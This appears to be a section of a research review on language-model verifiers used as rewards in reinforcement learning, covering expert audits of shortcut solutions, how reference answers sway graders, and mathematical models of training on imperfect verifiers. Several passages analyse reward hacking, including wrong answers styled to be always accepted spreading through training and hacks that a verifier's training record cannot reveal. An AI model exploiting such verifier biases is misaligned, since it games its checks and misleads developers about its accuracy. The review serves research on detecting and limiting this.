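To measure how common shortcuts are, the team took 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. An expert with a doctorate in the field labelled each solution without knowing which model had written it. The team also built an automatic detector in which each of the three models voted on the other two models' solutions. The detector received the question and the solution but no reference answer. In the table, the column for a detector that never flags anything is calculated from the experts' labels.

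| Subject | Solutions that experts called shortcuts | Detector's agreement with experts | Agreement from never flagging anything | Experts' shortcuts that the detector caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45.9% | 79.6% | 54.1% | 76% |
| Physics | 26.5% | 81.6% | 73.5% | 58% |
| Chemistry | 33.0% | 64.9% | 67.0% | 44% |
| All | 35.2% | 75.4% | 64.8% | 61% |

In chemistry, the detector matched the experts' labels less often than a program that marked every solution error-free. Some of the mismatch may be because experts disagree with each other, but only one expert labelled each solution, so we can't tell from the labels how often two chemists would have agreed.

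The team chose these solutions partly by an earlier automatic verdict, to get enough suspicious ones, so the 35.2% doesn't estimate how often models take shortcuts in general. For a broader estimate, the team ran the detector on 3,528 solutions by eleven models. Among solutions with right answers, the share it flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a much older and weaker model.

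Ren and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the detector missed 39% of the experts' shortcuts and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. But at those error rates, the detector would overcount shortcuts wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions contained one. The error rates do seem to vary, since the detector flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, but the 8.2% for Gemini could still be too high or too low.

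The rate also varied by question type, from 16% on PHYBench, where answers are formulas, to 42% on the mathematics questions in HLE. The team suggests that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas, though it did not test this directly. If so, developers who choose training questions for their short, checkable answers are also choosing the ones most open to shortcuts.

When the team told models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were both correct and free of flagged shortcuts also fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models mostly declined to answer instead of finding a proper derivation. A verifier that rejected shortcuts during training might therefore accept no responses to many hard questions at first.

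### What the reference answer does to a verifier that reads the working

A verifier that reads the derivation may still grade it mainly on the final answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested this with HLE physics questions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. (Yeadon also led the Durham marking study.) They reviewed 99 questions closely and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. If they kept one of these questions, they used a corrected answer.

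GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote solutions in numbered steps to 79 of the questions. Physicists looked for the first false step in each solution, as did language models in a separate debate, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no errors, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the working.

Eight models then checked each solution for errors, first without the reference answer and then with it. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the solutions. The team scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound solutions they passed. Their mean score rose from 0.637 without the reference answer to 0.796 with it.

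Nearly all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong final answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and flawed working, the share flagged fell by 8 points, which could be due to chance. The prompt included a warning that a correct final answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. A program that only compared final answers would have caught none of those 24 but still scored 0.888 on the same test, higher than the models' average.

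The team then kept the solutions fixed and changed the reference. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, it gave seven of the verifiers the solution's own wrong answer as the reference and told them it was known to be correct. The verifiers flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than with the true reference, and 39 points less often than with no reference. In 177 cases, a verifier had found the exact first error without a reference. The same verifier passed the solution in 2 of those cases when given the true reference, and in 98 when given the solution's wrong answer.

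The opposite change was just as damaging. When the team paired 50 sound solutions with a wrong reference answer, taken from another model's response to the same question, the verifiers flagged these solutions 58 points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they placed the supposed error in the middle of the working instead of at the conclusion. A wrong reference answer can lead a verifier to report a mistake in a valid derivation, and someone who reads its explanation may not realize that the reference caused it.

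This is good evidence that the reference answer changes how a verifier judges the working. The evidence about right answers with bad working is weaker, because there were only 24 such solutions and most of their errors were harmless. In eight, the errors were in passages that the model abandoned or repaired. In seven they were in side remarks, and in another seven they were slips that did not affect the result. Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument. One of these was about whether a resonance frequency of a violin rises or falls when a player clips a mute to the bridge. The model correctly said that it falls, but its reason was that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

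Yeadon and colleagues found bad working in only two of 237 solutions, a far smaller share than the 26.5% of physics solutions that experts labelled as shortcuts in the study by Ren and colleagues. The difference is probably mainly due to how each study defined bad working. Yeadon and colleagues counted only false statements, so a plausible formula with no derivation was not an error, while Ren and colleagues counted it as a shortcut if the derivation was the point of the question. Ren and colleagues also chose their sample to contain more suspicious solutions. Anyone training a verifier to read the working therefore has to decide first whether a missing justification makes a solution wrong.

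### Valid proofs that verifiers reject

When verifiers reject valid mathematical proofs, the stated reason is also usually a missing justification. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts checked 888 proofs that language models had written for university and doctoral exam problems. Eleven models then judged the same proofs without a reference solution.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
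|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and Intern-S2-Preview-35B seldom rejected a valid proof but accepted about three-fifths of the invalid ones. That acceptance rate looks worse than it is, because a proof counted as invalid if the experts found even a small, repairable error. GPT-5.5 accepted the fewest invalid proofs of the five models, but it also rejected about a fifth of the valid ones.

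Kong and colleagues sorted the false rejects of two verifiers into classes. One class, over-strict penalization, contains proofs that a verifier rejected for leaving out steps that mathematicians conventionally omit, or for a harmless flaw in presentation. One such proof used a standard linear approximation without repeating its routine derivation. This class covers 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 false rejects and 12 of Intern-S2's 17.

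The other class, interpretation mismatch, is closer to the criticism about unfamiliar derivations. In these cases, the verifier rejected a proof for using a different but equivalent definition or convention. The paper's example involves the Borel sets, which are the sets that can be built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. The verifier rejected a proof for starting from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both give the same sets. Intern-S2 made five mistakes of this kind and GPT-5.5 made none.

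These counts suggest that verifiers reject valid proofs much more often for brevity than for an unusual starting point. They don't rule out a bias against unfamiliar methods, because the classification has no category for it. A verifier may fill in the steps omitted from a standard proof but mark a gap in an unfamiliar proof that omits just as much. The classification would count that rejection as over-strict, the same as a rejection for brevity alone.

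On 31 doctoral-level problems that eleven models had both solved and graded, the models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78), but they tended to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49). GPT-5.5 wrote the best proofs and accepted only 53% of the valid ones. The second correlation is weak evidence of a trend because it comes from only eleven models, but it gives no reason to expect that using a stronger model will be enough to stop valid proofs from being rejected.

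### What a reference solution and a marking scheme add

None of those eleven models saw a reference solution, so their false rejects can't have come from comparing a proof with one. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) measured how a reference affects grading in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. (This is a different Ma from the one behind *General-Reasoner*.) They collected 435 proofs that three language models wrote for 145 competition problems. Experts marked each proof out of 7, with instructions to give full credit to valid methods that differed from the official solution.

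Six models then marked the proofs with no reference, with the official solution, with a marking scheme, or with both. A marking scheme lists how many points each part of the argument is worth. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the official solutions, and the experts used the same schemes. The table gives the average error in points for four of the models and, in brackets, how far they marked too high or too low on average.

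| Model that marked the proofs | Neither | Official solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |

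Without a reference, every model gave marks that were too high. The official solution helped a little, and the marking scheme helped much more. Part of the scheme's benefit was that it showed how these particular experts would divide the points. When the team replaced that scheme with a newly written one, o3's marks moved further from the experts'.

On proofs that experts gave 5 to 7 points, o3 gave 0.8 points more on average with the official solution and scheme than without them. Most of the reduction in marks fell on bad proofs, which o3 had overmarked by 1.7 points when it had neither. This is the best evidence so far that a reference doesn't mainly teach models to penalize other methods, since that should have lowered the marks of good proofs. The average could still hide a few valid proofs that lost marks for using an unusual method.

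The team's final system, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 runs with both documents. When its marks were too low, it had usually penalized an early slip too harshly, deducted twice for one flaw, or required too much detail. When its marks were too high, the proof often followed the structure of the marking scheme or used advanced techniques while its central claim was false. A policy model that learned to write that way would earn marks for invalid proofs.

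In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) tried to accommodate different methods by collecting many solutions to each problem from an online forum. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups the solutions by their main ideas, picks the solution most like the candidate proof, and writes a marking scheme from it. In one version, a proof earns the points for a step by proving the reference's intermediate result or an equivalent one. If the proof contradicts the reference at a step, the system treats that step as wrong.

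A contradiction between a proof and its reference shows an error in the proof if the reference is correct and the two make incompatible claims. But a model could mistake a different route for a contradiction, and the reference may be wrong, because the filter for forum posts keeps any serious attempt, even a possibly incorrect one. The matching step compares solutions by the main steps they share and, if references tie, picks the one listed first. A proof that shares no main step with any reference would therefore be graded against an arbitrary one, although such proofs most need protection from being marked wrong for taking a different route.

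The results resemble those for the official solutions and marking schemes in the table above. These are the average errors in points out of 7:

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro used | Solutions to the 2025 international and US olympiads | Solutions to problems shortlisted for earlier international olympiads |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Nearest reference solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
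| Nearest reference and a marking scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| The same, with points for equivalent steps | 1.26 | 1.20 |

Without a reference, Gemini's marks were further from the experts' than if it had given every proof the average mark, which would have produced errors of about 1.87 and 1.68. It still ranked the proofs reasonably well, and its marks had correlations of 0.60 or more with the experts'. Giving credit for equivalent steps improved the marks a little further, but the results combine all the proofs, so we can't tell whether those with unusual methods benefited.

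### Whether instructions can protect other methods

To address this criticism, a developer can tell the verifier to accept any valid method. The eleven models that judged proofs for *AdvancedMathBench* had that instruction, and GPT-5.5 still rejected a fifth of the valid proofs. Like the Durham study, *AdvancedMathBench* didn't test the models without the instruction, so we can't tell how much it helped.

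Ma and colleagues gave three models the official solution and marking scheme, and compared three instructions for using them. The flexible instruction was to follow the scheme but give equivalent credit to valid alternatives. The strict one was to penalize any deviation, and the minimal one gave little guidance on how to use the scheme. The table again gives the average error and, in brackets, the average overmarking or undermarking.

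| Model | Flexible | Minimal | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.04 (+0.17) | 1.10 (−0.30) |
| o4-mini | 1.37 (+0.76) | 1.36 (+0.72) | 1.27 (+0.40) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 (+0.63) | 1.42 (+0.83) | 1.23 (+0.32) |

The strict instruction, which forbade deviations, lowered marks by 0.3 to 0.4 points compared with the flexible one, which explicitly permitted them. This made o3's marks less accurate, so the answers probably deserved some of the points they lost. The other two models were already too generous, and the strict instruction made their marks more accurate. The flexible instruction did not consistently produce higher marks than the minimal one, and the average difference was small.

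The flexible instruction did help all three models rank the proofs of each problem. It raised the rank correlation with the experts from 0.46 under the strict instruction to 0.50 for o3, from 0.44 to 0.48 for o4-mini, and from 0.48 to 0.53 for Gemini. GRPO compares responses to the same question, so this small gain may matter more in training than the average mark. The gain is only indirect evidence about alternative methods, because the team did not report separate marks for the proofs that used them.

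Training changed verdicts much more than these instructions did. Kong and colleagues used experts' verdicts to train their own verifier, which does receive a reference solution. When they added difficult training examples, mostly invalid proofs, the verifier accepted only 56.8% of valid proofs in a held-out test. They then had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, and added the repaired versions as valid examples. Acceptance of valid proofs rose to 81.4%, while rejection of invalid ones fell only from 79.8% to 77.0%.

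The test had only 94 proofs, so these percentages are rough, but a change of 25 points is hard to dismiss. It suggests that a verifier trained mostly on flawed proofs learns to reject too much, and that a developer can correct this by adding valid ones. If the added proofs used several different methods, they might also make the verifier less likely to reject valid proofs that use unfamiliar methods. This experiment doesn't show whether that would work, because repairing a flawed proof usually keeps its original method.

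### From proofs to physics, chemistry and biology

Most of the evidence about rejecting valid working comes from mathematics, where a proof has to justify every step a reader could reasonably question. A physics solution can make an approximation without proving that the error is small, and physicists often linearize an equation without comment. A verifier with GPT-5.5's standard for proofs might therefore reject valid physics solutions even more often. However, a physics or chemistry problem usually has a numerical or symbolic result that the verifier can check, while many proofs have no final answer.

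*ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison with expert marking in science. (The lead author is not the Zhao of *AutoVerifier*.) Two olympiad gold medalists in each subject marked five models' answers to the 2025 international physics and chemistry olympiads. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were given the official answer, the full solution and the marking scheme, and marked the same answers. For each of the five models, the Gemini totals were within one point of the medalists', out of 30 in physics and 60 in chemistry.

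This is encouraging because the questions call for long derivations and the schemes award points for intermediate steps. It suggests that detailed marking schemes help with grading physics and chemistry as they do with proofs. But the team adjusted the system on these same answers, adding the experts' reasons for their marks and special rules for known problems, such as wrong chemistry answers that look much like the right one. The agreement might be lower on a new exam.

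Total scores are also weak evidence of how well a verifier grades unfamiliar derivations. A verifier could take two points from a valid but unusual solution, give two undeserved points elsewhere, and still match the total. Zhao and colleagues also report strong correlations on individual items, which makes large errors of this kind unlikely to be common. But if only a few answers used an unusual method, the verifier could misgrade all of them without lowering the correlation much.

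Chemistry may be harder to grade than these totals suggest when there is no official marking scheme. Ren and colleagues' detector, which had neither a scheme nor a reference, agreed with experts much less often in chemistry than in physics or mathematics. A chemist can often identify a compound by ruling out the alternatives, and judging whether that argument is complete requires knowing which alternatives were plausible.

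There is almost no evidence on how well verifiers grade reasoning in biology. *ScienceArena* includes the 2023 International Biology Olympiad but scores it from an answer key, so no verifier had to assess the reasoning. Biological explanations also differ from proofs in that two accounts of, for example, why a population declined can both fit the evidence but emphasize different causes. A marking scheme built from one account may award no points for the other.

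## Mathematical models of training on an imperfect verifier

A verifier that wrongly rejects one correct answer in seven might only slow training down, or it might push the model in the wrong direction. Its accuracy on a fixed set of answers isn't enough to tell which will happen. Several teams have modeled the effects mathematically, under assumptions that only partly fit science answers.

### How far a verifier is from chance

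The models describe a verifier by two rates. The true accept rate (TPR, for true positive rate) is the share of correct answers that it accepts, which is the same as recall. The false accept rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The difference between them is J:

J = TPR − FPR

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

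Two verifiers can have similar values of J and make very different mistakes. The VerifyBench results in mathematics imply a J of about 0.45 for General-Verifier and 0.52 for xVerify-8B, but General-Verifier accepted about 43% of the wrong answers and xVerify-8B only about 4%.

J also depends on the question. A perfect matcher has a J of 1 when the key is right, but −1 on the critical damping question, where the wrong key reverses every verdict. If the key is a wrong answer that hardly any solver would give, J is close to 0.

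### Why the sign of J sets the direction

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether verifier errors change only the speed of learning or also its outcome. In their model, a question has correct and wrong answers, and the verifier makes random errors at fixed rates.

Suppose a share p of the model's answers is wrong. The average reward is TPR × (1 − p) + FPR × p. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, which leaves these expected values:

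- Correct answers: TPR − average = J × p
- Wrong answers: FPR − average = −J × (1 − p)

The gap between what correct and wrong answers get is J, the TPR minus the FPR, whatever the value of p. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3, the gap is 0.5. Correct answers get +0.25 and wrong ones −0.25 when half the answers are wrong. When 90% are wrong, correct answers get +0.45 and wrong ones −0.05.

The subtraction removes the reward that right and wrong answers have in common. Without it, wrong answers in this example would earn 0.3 on average and no answer would earn less than 0, so training would reinforce accepted wrong answers without directly discouraging anything. With unlimited samples this would do no harm, because probabilities must add up to 100% and reinforcing correct answers more strongly would make wrong ones less likely. But a group may have only eight samples, so chance would strongly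 affect which answers training reinforced.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. For the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, Rad and colleagues derive this rate of change for the share of wrong answers:

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Nothing else on the right-hand side can be negative, so the sign of J alone determines the direction of change. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out, and a smaller J mainly slows this. If J is 0, there is no systematic change, and if J is below 0, wrong answers take over. The rate is also 0 when p is 1, so even a perfect verifier can't help with a question that the model never gets right.

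Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, to write Python programs. They used unit tests as the true standard and flipped the results at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | False accept rate | False reject rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
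| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction around 0 is clear. The claim that noise affects only speed is less certain, because the noisier runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps. The team says it can't tell where the runs would have ended.

In the two runs with a J of 0.3, false accepts did more harm than false rejects. The paper presents this as support for its formulas for late training, but those formulas predict the fastest final progress when there are no false rejects, which would make false rejects the more harmful error. The equation above, which divides by σ, offers a better explanation. When only 12.8% of answers are correct, a verifier that makes only false rejects gives out few rewards, so σ is about 0.19, compared with about 0.44 for a verifier that makes only false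 accepts. Early learning is therefore about 2.3 times as fast with only false rejects.

The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than expected for such a small J. The team thinks this may be partly because the training software cut off overlong responses and scored them 0, which lowered the real J.

The predicted endpoint also changes if developers add a KL penalty, a common term that penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J weakens the reward's effect, so more wrong answers remain however long training continues.

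### What an average J hides

The analysis assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept every kind of correct answer. Results on labelled test sets contradict this for science, since verifiers wrongly reject some equivalent formulas much more often than plain matches.

In an invented example, a policy model gives three kinds of answer to a question. Conventional correct answers make up 40% and the verifier accepts them with probability 0.95. Unfamiliar correct answers make up 10% and pass half the time. The other 50% are wrong and pass with probability 0.30. The average reward is

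0.40 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.58

The verifier accepts 86% of correct answers overall and 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.56, well above the threshold. The advantages are +0.37 for conventional correct answers, −0.08 for unfamiliar correct answers and −0.28 for wrong answers, so training discourages unfamiliar correct answers as well as wrong ones. Dividing by σ would roughly double all three advantages without changing their signs.

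The simplest rule for what happens next is that each share grows or shrinks in proportion to its advantage. If x is the share of one kind of answer, r its chance of acceptance and m the average reward, then

dx/dt = x × (r − m)

To compare the unfamiliar answers (u) with the conventional ones (c), take the logarithm of their ratio and differentiate it. The average reward cancels:

d/dt ln(u/c) = (0.50 − m) − (0.95 − m) = −0.45

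The ratio starts at 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, so after time t it is

u/c = 0.25 × e^(−0.45t)

It halves every 1.5 units of time. The table follows the same rule for all three kinds.

| Kind of answer | Start | t = 2 | t = 5 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional correct | 40% | 69.3% | 93.0% | 99.5% |
| Unfamiliar correct | 10% | 7.0% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Wrong | 50% | 23.6% | 4.5% | 0.2% |

Accuracy rises from 50% to almost 100% in this run, which is a success by the usual measures. J also rises, from 0.56 to about 0.65, even though the verifier hasn't changed, because the policy has stopped writing most of the correct answers that the verifier would reject. Someone who tested the verifier only on the trained model's answers would conclude that it seldom rejects correct ones.

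The share of unfamiliar answers shrinks when their chance of acceptance is below the average reward, which rises during training. If the same policy had started with 90% wrong answers, 8% conventional correct ones and 2% unfamiliar ones, the average reward would have been about 0.36 and the unfamiliar answers would have had an advantage of +0.14, so their share would have grown at first and shrunk later.

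The ratio can also fall when the verifier is unbiased. In the fuller version of their model, Rad and colleagues allow several kinds of correct answer, all with the same chance of acceptance. The kind that starts out most common still crowds out the others, even with a perfect verifier, because each update raises the trained model's score for a common answer more than for a rare one. With the starting shares above, the ratio in this version at first falls almost as fast under a perfect verifier as under the biased one. A loss of variety in a real training run could therefore come from the algorithm, the verifier or both. Separating them would require a matching run with a verifier that accepts both kinds of correct answer equally often.

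### Correcting rewards for known error rates

A developer who knows how often a verifier errs may be able to adjust the rewards for its errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. Both treat errors as random flips whose rates depend only on whether the answer is correct.

The backward correction replaces each reward r with

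(r − false accept rate) / J

With a false accept rate of 10% and a false reject rate of 20%, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. An accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, while a wrong answer averages 0. The corrected rewards are right on average, but when J is small, dividing by it makes individual rewards very large and training erratic.

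The forward correction needs only the false reject rate, here 0.2. It weights an accepted answer by that rate (+0.2) and a rejected answer by that rate minus 1 (−0.8). These weights average 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so on average training shifts probability from wrong answers to correct ones.

GRPO's usual normalization would cancel both corrections. Each one only shifts the two possible rewards and, in the backward case, also stretches them. Subtracting the group average removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the stretch, so the advantages would be the same as with uncorrected rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalization and put the corrected values directly into the update.

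This makes it hard to say why the corrections help. If a verifier rejects all eight answers in a group, GRPO gives each an advantage of 0, while the forward correction gives each −0.8. The main test with simulated noise compared the starting model, clean rewards, noisy rewards and the two corrections. It included no run that skipped the normalization without also correcting the rewards, so some of the benefit may come from skipping the normalization alone.

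### Measured error rates on MATH-500

Cai and colleagues also counted the errors real verifiers made on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, using one answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of the 500 problems. The rule-based verifier made 52 false rejects (10.4% of answers) and no false accepts. The language-model verifier made 81 false rejects (16.2%) and 168 false accepts (33.6%). One answer it falsely accepted contained a miscopied sum followed by a string of empty answer boxes.

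The paper doesn't name the language model that produced these counts, but its experiments use TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The team gives TinyV the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. If TinyV also produced these counts, they show how a small model grades without a reference and are weak evidence about verifiers that compare answers against one.

The percentages are shares of all 500 answers, so they can't go straight into the formula for J. The false reject rate is 81 divided by the number of correct answers, and the false accept rate is 168 divided by the number of wrong ones. The paper doesn't give either count, but no split of the 500 answers into correct and wrong makes J higher than about 0.04, so this language-model verifier was at best hardly better than chance.

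That fits what happened when the team used language-model verdicts as the reward. These are average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.2 |
| Language-model verdicts | 29.6 |
| Rules | 41.1 |
| Rules, with TinyV rechecking some rejected answers | 39.3 |
| The same, with the forward correction | 43.1 |

Rechecking rejected answers did slightly worse than using the rules alone, probably because TinyV accepted some wrong answers that the rules had rejected. The forward correction used the same rechecks, covering about a tenth of the rejected answers, to estimate the false reject rate. This estimate assumes that the rules never accept a wrong answer and that TinyV is right whenever it overturns a rejection. The second assumption is doubtful if TinyV made those errors on MATH-500.

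The team also simulated errors that depended on how an answer was written. The false accept rate was always 20%, but the false reject rate was 5% for some formats and 45% for others, so J was 0.75 or 0.35, both well above 0. But training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the uncorrected rewards lowered its average score from 20.3 to 17.6, which the J analysis doesn't predict. Training with the two corrections raised the score to 31.2 and 31.9.

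This result suggests that corrections can help overall even when errors depend on format, but it doesn't show that they protect the formats the verifier rejects most often. In the three-answer example, the backward correction would use the average rates of 86% and 30%. Conventional correct answers would then earn 1.16 on average and unfamiliar ones 0.36. Correct answers would average 1, as intended, but the unfamiliar ones would still fall below the average of 0.5 for all answers and become less likely. The paper acknowledges that some bias remains when verdicts depend on features other than correctness.

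To fix this, a developer would need a separate error rate for each kind of answer. Estimating those rates in science would take experts who could recognize the unfamiliar correct answers. A verifier that could reliably recognize them wouldn't need the correction.

### Errors that cluster on the same question

Both models so far treat errors on different answers as independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rule-based verifiers' failures had an intraclass correlation of 0.53 across eight answers to the same question. This statistic is 0 if failures are no more alike within a question than between questions, and 1 if the verifier fails on either all or none of the answers to each question.

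With a correlation of 0.53, eight verdicts give about as much information on the failure rate as 1.7 independent ones, by the standard formula 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53). Sampling more answers to the same question would therefore do little to average out the errors. Gupta and Joshi caution that some of the correlation may come from some questions being harder than others.

In science, a wrong answer key or a reference formula that is hard to rearrange can make the verifier misgrade many answers to the same question.

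Clustered errors can do less harm to training than scattered ones. When all eight answers in a group are correct, wrongly rejecting all of them has no effect on training, but wrongly rejecting only one gives that answer an advantage of −2.65. This may help explain a result in the survey, where flipping the rewards of whole groups did less damage than flipping those of individual answers.

### Errors that the policy can learn to produce

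Gupta and Joshi distinguish random verifier errors from systematic ones, which depend on a property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A policy model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

A fourth kind of answer in the invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 0.1% of the policy's answers are wrong but use a style that the verifier always accepts, and 49.9% are other wrong answers. J is still 0.56 at the start. Under the same growth rule, the share of correct answers rises to about 99.5% by t = 12.5. The always-accepted wrong answers then slowly overtake the conventional correct ones, because the verifier accepts only 95% of those. Correct answers fall back to about 50% by t = 120 and below 2% by t = 200, while the average reward keeps rising toward 1.

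J turns negative at about t = 12.5, when nearly all the remaining wrong answers are of the kind that always passes. Its sign still gives the direction of training at each moment, but the value measured before training does not last. An audit of 1,000 answers at the start would probably contain at most one wrong answer of that kind.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that accepted errors can also spread when the verifier gives them exactly the same reward as correct answers. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If a is the share of answers that the verifier accepts and h is the share of those that are hacks, the share of correct answers is a × (1 − h). Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the hacked share rises from 10% to 30%. The reward has gone up, but correct answers have fallen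 from 45% to 42%. In general, the reward rises while correctness falls when

a × dh/dt > (1 − h) × da/dt

The left side is what correctness loses as accepted answers shift toward hacks, and the right side is what it gains from higher acceptance.

The hacked share can grow because a model doesn't store its answers separately. An update that makes one answer more likely also changes others that resemble it. For each group of answers, Moya and colleagues define a score s, which is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make that group more likely. With H for hacks, G for correct answers and N for rejected ones, the hacked share grows when

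(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The paper calls the first term leakage. It is positive when the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct answers. The second term, hack bias, is never negative, and it increases with the hacked share if the scores stay the same. A larger hacked share can therefore lead to further growth in that share. Negative leakage can outweigh hack bias and make the hacked share shrink.

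To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose training can change only how confident answers sound, and each group's score is its average confidence relative to the average for all answers. Correct answers make up 40% and score +1, hacks make up 10% and score +2, and rejected answers make up 50% and score −1.2. Leakage is 1 × 2.2 = 2.2 and hack bias is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the hacked share grows. Confidence spreads even though it does not itself affect the verifier's grade, because accepted answers sound more confident than rejected ones, and hacks sound the most confident.

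Correct answers would also become more common in this case, at the expense of rejected ones. Correct answers would become less common if they were slightly more hedged than average and the hacks were much more confident. That is plausible for science questions where a careful answer states its assumptions, but nobody has measured these scores for a science verifier.

The model leaves out rejections of correct answers, which are the most common verifier errors in the test sets and the physics audit. The analysis also uses exact average updates without GRPO's normalization. Gupta and Joshi consider the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO the largest open problem in the field, and this model solves only part of it.

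Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from the training record whether hacks exist if the verifier is the record's only source of information about correctness. The record would look the same if every accepted answer were right, so no monitoring program could detect the difference. For the same reason, no adjustment based on that record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking correct answers. A KL penalty doesn't avoid the problem, because it depends only on the policy and the verifier.

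These proofs allow for every possible pattern of right and wrong among the accepted answers. A chemist can rule out most of those patterns, and a different language model can rule out some. The team proposes auditing some accepted answers for true correctness and using the results to make hacks less likely and correct answers more likely. This works at the current policy if the correction is strong enough to overcome the effect of the verifier's rewards. In the team's experiments on simple decision problems and one language model, partial auditing reduced hacks and increased correct answers. In science, the audits would have to come from a source that doesn't share the verifier's mistakes and continue during training to catch hacks that were too rare to find at the start.

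## Training runs that use a verifier as the reward

A verifier's error rates can change during training because the policy model's answers change. Researchers have studied this by training models with different verifiers and comparing the reward with a second, usually stronger check. Most of these runs use mathematics, but some use science questions.

### Adding a language model to the rules

Huang and colleagues, mostly at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, first measured how often three rule-based verifiers accept correct answers. The simplest, which mainly matches strings, accepted an average of 86% of correct answers on four sets of mathematics questions, but only 35% on WebInstruct-Verified, the science-heavy collection that Ma and colleagues built. The rate for the more capable math-verify fell from 93% to 47%. Both still accepted very few wrong answers.

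The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems. One run used math-verify alone, and the others used hybrids in which a language model rechecked the answers that math-verify rejected. The team repeated some of the runs on Skywork-OR1, another mathematics set, and on WebInstruct-Verified. For DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1, the table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. For WebInstruct-Verified, it gives the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

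| Source of the reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3 | – | – |
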